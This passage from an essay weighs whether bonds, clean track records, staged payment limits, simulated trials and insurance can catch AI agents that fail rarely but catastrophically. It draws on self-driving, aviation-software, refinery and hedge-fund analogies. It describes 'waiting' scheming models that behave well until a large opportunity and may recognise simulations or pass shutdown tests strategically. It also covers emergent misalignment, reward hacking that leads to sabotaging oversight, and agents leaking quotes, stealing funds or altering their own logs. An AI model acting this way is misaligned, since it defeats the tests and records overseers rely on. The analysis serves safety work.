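If most operators stay with the same developer, a retired version's record is useful only if its successor behaves similarly. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an operator loads an agent's instructions and memories onto a different model. They told three open-weight models to act as an assistant that never bends the rules, and gave them invented memories of resisting pressure, such as refusing a manager who wanted to skip a verification step. Each agent explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then faced one, and then responded when someone challenged its decision.

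In 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields, switching the model sometimes significantly changed how often the agent followed the rules and sometimes made no measurable difference. The instructions and memories greatly improved one model's compliance but had almost no effect on the other two. Asking the agents in advance would not have revealed these differences, because every model promised to comply.

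The three models came from different developers, and two versions from the same developer may have more in common. That isn't a safe assumption, though, because deceptive negotiating returned in Anthropic's Fable 5 after Opus 4.8 had behaved better.

Operators could give a retired version's record less weight when judging its successor. Suppose the retired version forfeited ten bonds in 400,000 tasks, or one in 40,000, and its successor forfeits two in its first 8,000.

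| Weight given to the old record | Estimated forfeiture rate of the new version |
|---|---|
| Full | 1 in 34,000 tasks |
| One-tenth | 1 in 16,000 tasks |
| None | 1 in 4,000 tasks |

If the old version's record counts in full, its good conduct almost completely hides the new version's leaks. Ignoring the old record avoids this, but two forfeitures are little evidence, and a developer could then escape a bad record by releasing a new version.

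*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for companies that monitor their agents. When the underlying model changes, the company would suspend the agent, discard its old behavioural baseline and let it resume work only after it passed new tests. Kang and colleagues also recommend testing the agent's behaviour after every change of model. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak from a model that leaks once in 1,000 tasks, testers would have to run about 3,000 tasks and check every message. That is a month's work for one restaurant group's agent, but only three tasks each if 1,000 groups share the work. The estimate assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in the kitchens.

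## Can selection guard against a failure that happens only once?

If a leaky model passes a test of 3,000 tasks, forfeitures may still remove it later, but some failures leave no opportunity to do so. Suppose the restaurant group lets its agent pay suppliers from a $2 million account, and an instance sends the whole balance to a stranger. The $5,000 bond covers 0.25% of the loss. The group goes bankrupt, so it will never rent a different model.

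If a model bankrupts one group, other groups can still learn from the failure and drop the model, much as selection worked among Alchian's firms. They can't do this if the model bankrupts every group at once. In the worst case that Müller and colleagues consider, the collapse of human society, nobody would be left to choose a replacement model.

An operator can't always post a bond as large as the harm it might cause, because it can lose no more than it owns. A firm worth $10 million that risks doing $1 billion of damage to others can lose at most 1% of that amount.

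Selection against a failure that happens only once would have to rely on evidence from before the failure, and most of that evidence is a record of good conduct. Müller and colleagues warned in their July 2026 reply to Boudry that testing conduct can easily miss rare catastrophic failures. They invoke the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration and want regulators to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

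### What a clean record rules out

How much a clean record proves depends mainly on its length. If a model fails with probability *p* on each task, it gets through *n* tasks without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

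The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After a million clean tasks, the true rate could still be as high as three failures per million. The 1,000 restaurant groups that share a model complete 100,000 tasks a day, so they would reach a million clean tasks in ten days. At three failures per million, they would expect a failure about every three days.

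| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed | Time for one group | Time for 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 82 years | 30 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 82,000 years | 82 years |

These figures assume that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only a quarter of them, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 12/*n*. The figures also assume that future tasks resemble past ones. If the agent's million clean tasks were all flour orders, it has no record of handling a $2 million account.

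*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation paper by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars, more than any known fleet had at the time, would need 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

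That is the time for a fleet that never kills anyone. If the cars instead killed people 20% less often than human drivers do, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Measuring a fleet's safety takes longer when its cars are safer.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which Butler and Finelli wrote at NASA in 1993, considers aircraft software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy that just met this standard would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

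Engineers can fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement, but rare faults can take too long to appear. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the standard, and the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. A developer that retrains a model after every forfeiture would have the same difficulty, because it would remove the common faults quickly but take longer to find each remaining one.

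Combining several programs doesn't avoid the problem. If two models each miss a fraudulent payment once in a million tasks, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same payment only once in a trillion tasks. Butler and Finelli point out, however, that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates. There is also reason to doubt that models' mistakes are independent, since many models share an ancestor or much of their training data.

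### Do small failures warn of large ones?

Minor crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so a fleet can establish its overall crash rate much sooner than its fatal crash rate. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, 1.6 million miles without a crash would show that the cars crash no more often than human drivers do, and the hundred cars could drive that far in a month.

Within days of the RAND report's publication, Peter Bishop, a safety engineer, proposed counting crashes. In the mailing-list thread *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016), he argued that seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from killing anyone, and that driverless cars would still have them. A fleet that crashed less should therefore kill fewer people. Martyn Thomas replied that this would hold only if the cars drove in the same range of conditions as human drivers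 and met each condition as often.

Small forfeitures could serve the same purpose as minor crashes. If the models that leak quotes are also the ones that would empty an account, operators can remove them before they cause a major loss. This is the best argument for expecting collateral to reduce catastrophic risk, and its strength depends on how many dangerous models also commit small breaches.

Suppose 10,000 operators each run one model, and 94% of the models are sound. Another 5% are reckless, meaning they often break small agreements and would also take a disastrous opportunity if one arose. The remaining 1% are waiting, meaning they keep every small agreement and defect only when the opportunity is large enough, as some of the models Mallen calls schemers might. Forfeitures then lead operators to shut down 95% of the reckless models without replacing them.

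| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound models | 9,400 | 9,400 |
| Reckless models | 500 | 25 |
| Waiting models | 100 | 100 |
| Dangerous share of all models | 6% | 1.3% |

If every dangerous model is equally likely to cause a disaster, this cuts the risk by 79%. But all 100 waiting models are still in use, and they now make up four-fifths of the dangerous ones. If a waiting model is ten times as likely as a reckless one to cause a disaster, perhaps because it acts when it is most likely to succeed, the risk falls by only 32%. More forfeitures would hardly help, because even removing the last 25 reckless models would leave the waiting ones in use.

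### One bad habit and many

Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that faults in a model often occur together. In the first example, mentioned earlier, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code in 2025, and it began to misbehave more widely.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on bad advice had the same effect. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in one field at a time. They then asked each copy 44 questions designed to draw out misbehaviour in general. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields produced broad misbehaviour, while training on correct answers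 did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehaviour than absurd ones.

The faults seem to have a common cause. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity, which they named the "toxic persona", in all the broadly misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misbehaviour, and weakening it in the retrained copies suppressed misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that such a structure is present before narrow training starts, so the bad examples draw on something the model already contains.

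Later experiments have repeated the effect in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports it in every model and field tested, with 17% to 35% of answers misaligned. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven, so a model may behave badly on some questions and normally on others.

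The purchasing agent probably learned to leak differently, by finding that leaks lowered the food bill. The closest case in Wang and colleagues' experiments is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on coding tasks without doing the work properly. This made the model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), similarly concludes that a local shortcut only sometimes grows into a wider habit of gaming evaluators. Still, an operator that found its agent leaking quotes would have good reason to worry about its bank account.

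These experiments start with a narrow fault and test for wider ones. The precursor argument also depends on the reverse, that a model capable of a disaster will first commit small breaches. In the example, five in six dangerous models do so, but nobody has measured that fraction for real models. The models in the experiments gave malicious answers to ordinary questions, so they resemble the reckless models, which forfeitures would catch anyway. The experiments provide no evidence about how many models would wait.

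### Fewer injuries before an explosion

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up an independent panel to examine safety at its five American refineries, as the federal agency investigating the accident had urged. James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, led the panel.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished hazards that usually hurt one worker at a time, such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from those that can lead to fires and explosions, such as leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and failed alarms. BP had concentrated on personal safety and greatly reduced injuries, but it wrongly took the falling injury rate as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of explosions.

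Falls and explosions have different causes, so preventing falls does little to prevent explosions. Likewise, a model that never leaks a quote may still misread an unusual payment instruction. The database deletions described earlier also depended on what the agent could access. An agent's good behavior with suppliers would not have shown whether an old password let it into the backups.

The panel also warned that time without a major accident does not prove that all is well, and may make people complacent. An operator whose agent has kept its bond for two years might therefore raise the agent's payment limit and stop reading its messages, which would increase the damage the agent could do.

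Texas City did have warnings, though. Two other fatal incidents had occurred at the refinery in 2004. The panel found that, at all five refineries, BP did not ensure timely compliance with its own standards for inspecting equipment, maintaining critical alarms and investigating near misses. Those failings were much more closely connected with explosions than the number of workers who tripped was. After its own investigation, the federal agency called on BP to improve incident reporting and adopt new safety indicators, according to *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*.

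Small failures are therefore useful warnings when they share a cause with the large one. For theft from the account, operators should watch for an agent that makes payments just above its limit, tries to use passwords it was not given, or changes its own logs. Most of these actions would break no agreement with a supplier, so a bond on quotes would never record them. A separate bond could cover them, or the operator could suspend any agent that tries them.

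### Strategies that look good until they fail

Clean records can also mislead in a worse way, because some strategies produce a good record now by setting up a large loss later. In *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), the economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young illustrate this with an imaginary fund manager called Oz.

Oz has no skill at investing. He raises $100 million and sells about 111 bets on an event with a 10% chance of happening within the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. Each bet costs $100,000 and pays $1 million if the event occurs. Oz puts all the money, now about $111 million, into government bonds that pay 4%. Nine times out of ten the event doesn't occur, and the fund ends the year with $115.5 million. Investors see a return of 15.5%, well above the 4% they could have earned themselves, and Oz collects a fee. One time in ten he has to pay out $111 million,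 and the investors are left with only the interest.

Oz has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, and over those years he can expect to earn more than $19 million in fees. More modest claims are safer still. A manager who pretends to beat the market by 3% a year has a 74% chance of lasting ten years. Foster and Young prove that an unskilled manager can imitate any record of steady excess returns in this way, with a probability equal to 1 divided by the total excess growth. (For 3% over ten years, the total is 1.34, and 1/1.34 is 74%.)

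A purchasing agent could produce the same kind of record without any intention to deceive. Suppose the group caters for a hospital, and the agent has agreed to buy only from inspected suppliers. One model breaks the agreement and saves $1,000 a month. Each month there is a 1% chance that bad food causes an outbreak, which costs the group $500,000. The average loss is $5,000 a month, five times the saving. But of 1,000 groups running the model, about 886 would have no outbreak in a year and would save $12,000. If managers copy whichever group has the lowest food bill, they will adopt this model.

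A shared record would help if outbreaks happened separately, since the 1,000 groups would have about ten in the first month. But instances of one model are likely to find the same cheap supplier, and if they all buy from it, a contaminated batch reaches every group at once. With a shared supplier, there is an 89% chance that nobody sees anything wrong for a year, however carefully the groups pool their records.

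### Why a penalty may not sort them

Foster and Young also consider a penalty for poor results, which the manager deposits in advance. This is very close to a bond. Let *δ* be the deposit, *φ* the fee for a good record and *x* the total excess growth that a skilled manager can produce. A skilled manager who locks up the deposit gives up the chance to invest it, so the job is worth taking only if

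*φ* > *δ* × (*x* − 1).

An unskilled imitator earns the fee *φ* with probability 1/*x* and otherwise loses the deposit *δ*. The job is worth taking if *φ*/*x* > *δ* × (1 − 1/*x*). Multiplying both sides by *x* gives *φ* > *δ* × (*x* − 1), which is also the skilled manager's condition, so any deposit large enough to keep out the imitator also keeps out the skilled manager. With a $10 million deposit and a 3% excess return for ten years, both need a fee of more than $3.44 million.

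The two conditions match because the skilled manager could have earned the same high return on the deposit, which makes a deposit expensive for the very manager investors want. This doesn't apply to most AI operators. A restaurant group gives up only ordinary interest on its $5,000 bond if its agent is honest, but may also lose the bond if the agent is dishonest. A bond can therefore favour honest operators, as long as it is large enough for the risk. In the hospital example, a breach that saves $1,000 a month and comes to light 1% of the time would require a bond of more than $100,000.

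The difficulty of judging by results does carry over. Foster and Young conclude in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), the published version of their argument, that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by past returns alone. Delayed bonuses and clawbacks don't end the gaming unless investors can also see what the managers hold and what strategies they use. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* presents delay more favorably, proposing long contracts in which the payment date depends on a manager's cumulative performance. An adjudicator could similarly hold a bond for a year after the work ends, which would help with losses that emerge slowly but not with those that arrive after ten years.

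For the hospital, transparency would mean a list of the agent's suppliers. Anyone who compared it with the inspection register would see the breach on the first day, before anybody fell ill. The adjudicator could then take the bond at once. Because detection would be close to certain, any bond above $1,000 would be enough. Operators gain most from bonds that penalise an agent for taking the risk, before any disaster happens.

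### Raising the stakes in stages

A group can also limit how much an agent can lose before it has a track record. For example, the group could set an initial payment limit of $1,000 and double it after every 300 payments without a failure. By the rule of three, 300 such payments give 95% confidence that the failure rate at that limit is below about 1%. After ten doublings, the limit would be just over $1 million.

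A model that would steal once it could take $30,000 would do so when the limit reached $32,000. The group would lose $32,000 instead of $1 million, and other groups could drop the model. Because the limit doubles at each step, such a model never takes more than about twice the smallest sum it would steal.

A patient model might not take the $32,000. If it expects the limit to reach $1,024,000, it gains more on average by waiting whenever its chance of getting there exceeds about 3%. Staging works better if the limit stops at a sum the group can afford to lose, because a model then gains nothing by waiting for more. The operator needs an accurate record of the model's conduct at each limit and some reason to think it predicts conduct at the next. If a larger limit also brings new powers, such as opening accounts, the old record may be weak evidence of how the model will use them.

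Kalra and Paddock recommend something similar for self-driving cars. Since no amount of testing before the cars go on sale would remove the uncertainty, they propose pilot studies in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers share the liability. Regulators would plan from the start to review the results and change the rules.

### Trials where failure is cheap

Operators can also give an agent a false opportunity, such as a simulated account holding $2 million and a plausible way to steal the money. If the model takes the money, no one loses anything, and the operator can reject the model before it handles a real account.

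Simulation can also speed up testing when the work arrives slowly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, software that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing to meet their standard, but software that handles one a day needs only 1.3 years. A purchasing agent does about 100 tasks a day, and a developer can run many copies of it at once. But a tenth of a second is not enough time to negotiate a purchase, and somebody has to judge each result.

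A more sophisticated test can draw information from tasks on which the model behaved well. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each of many requests, even when it usually refused. One request might get a harmful answer once in 100 attempts and another once in a million. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of requests grew, so a line fitted to the top ten in a small test could be extended to a much larger set. When the paper used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

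The method of Jones and colleagues gets more information from a test than the rule of three, which uses only the fact that nothing went wrong. But they assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as those in deployment. A model that waits for a real $2 million account breaks that assumption if it can tell the real account from a simulated one.

Repeating such trials may not help much. If each one exposes a random half of the waiting models, five trials would leave about three of the original 100, but if half of the models recognise every simulation, five trials would leave 50. The tester therefore needs evidence that the model can't distinguish a trial from real work, and that different trials fail for different reasons. Butler and Finelli rejected the same assumption, that failures are independent, for aircraft software.

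Developers can also look inside the model. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona sometimes became active before behavioural tests showed any misalignment, and they suggest using such signals as an early warning. A restaurant group that only rents a model can't make this check, so it would depend on the developer to run it and report the result. A model that is waiting to misbehave might also lack this pattern, because the researchers identified it in models that misbehaved openly.

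### Insurers that can refuse

An insurer could guarantee a bond too large for the operator to post itself. The insurer would have to set a price before anything went wrong and would lose its own money if it judged badly, so it would have a reason to examine the agent in advance.

The insurer would learn very little from a clean record alone. Suppose the group wants $10 million of cover and its agent does 36,500 tasks a year. After a million clean tasks, the plausible failure rates run from zero to three per million, so the insurer's average payout could be between zero and about $1.1 million a year. To narrow that range, the insurer would need to know what the agent can buy and access, how it behaved in trials, whether its logs contain near misses, and which version of the model it runs.

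The insurer also has to know who else uses the model. Fire insurers can rely on most houses not burning down on the same night. If 1,000 clients run the same model with a hidden flaw, all of them might claim at once, for a total of $10 billion. An insurer that noticed this risk could charge more for popular models or limit how many clients use each one.

Insurers' refusal to cover a model may be more useful than their pricing of its risk. If suppliers deal only with bonded agents, a model that no insurer will cover stays out of use even if it has never forfeited collateral. This selects among models before the first loss and presses developers to supply the information insurers ask for. It will also keep out some sound models because they are new, as the hot stove effect does among operators.

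Insurers could end up following Oz's strategy themselves, since he was in effect selling insurance by taking payments now to cover an unlikely loss later. An insurer that charges too little for AI bonds will attract customers and report good profits until the claims arrive. Its regulator would have to know how much cover it has sold on each model and how much capital it holds.

The insurer can lose no more than that capital, so it has no financial reason to distinguish a failure that would bankrupt it from one that would do a thousand times as much damage. For failures that large, somebody has to be able to refuse permission whatever the price. Rana and Singh propose conditions of release that would do this. A system could not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision, its operator could revoke any variant, and it would have to pass shutdown tests set in advance.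 A regulator can check most of these conditions from the system's permissions, without estimating how often it will fail. The shutdown tests are different, because a model waiting for a real opportunity might pass them until shutting down would make it miss that opportunity.
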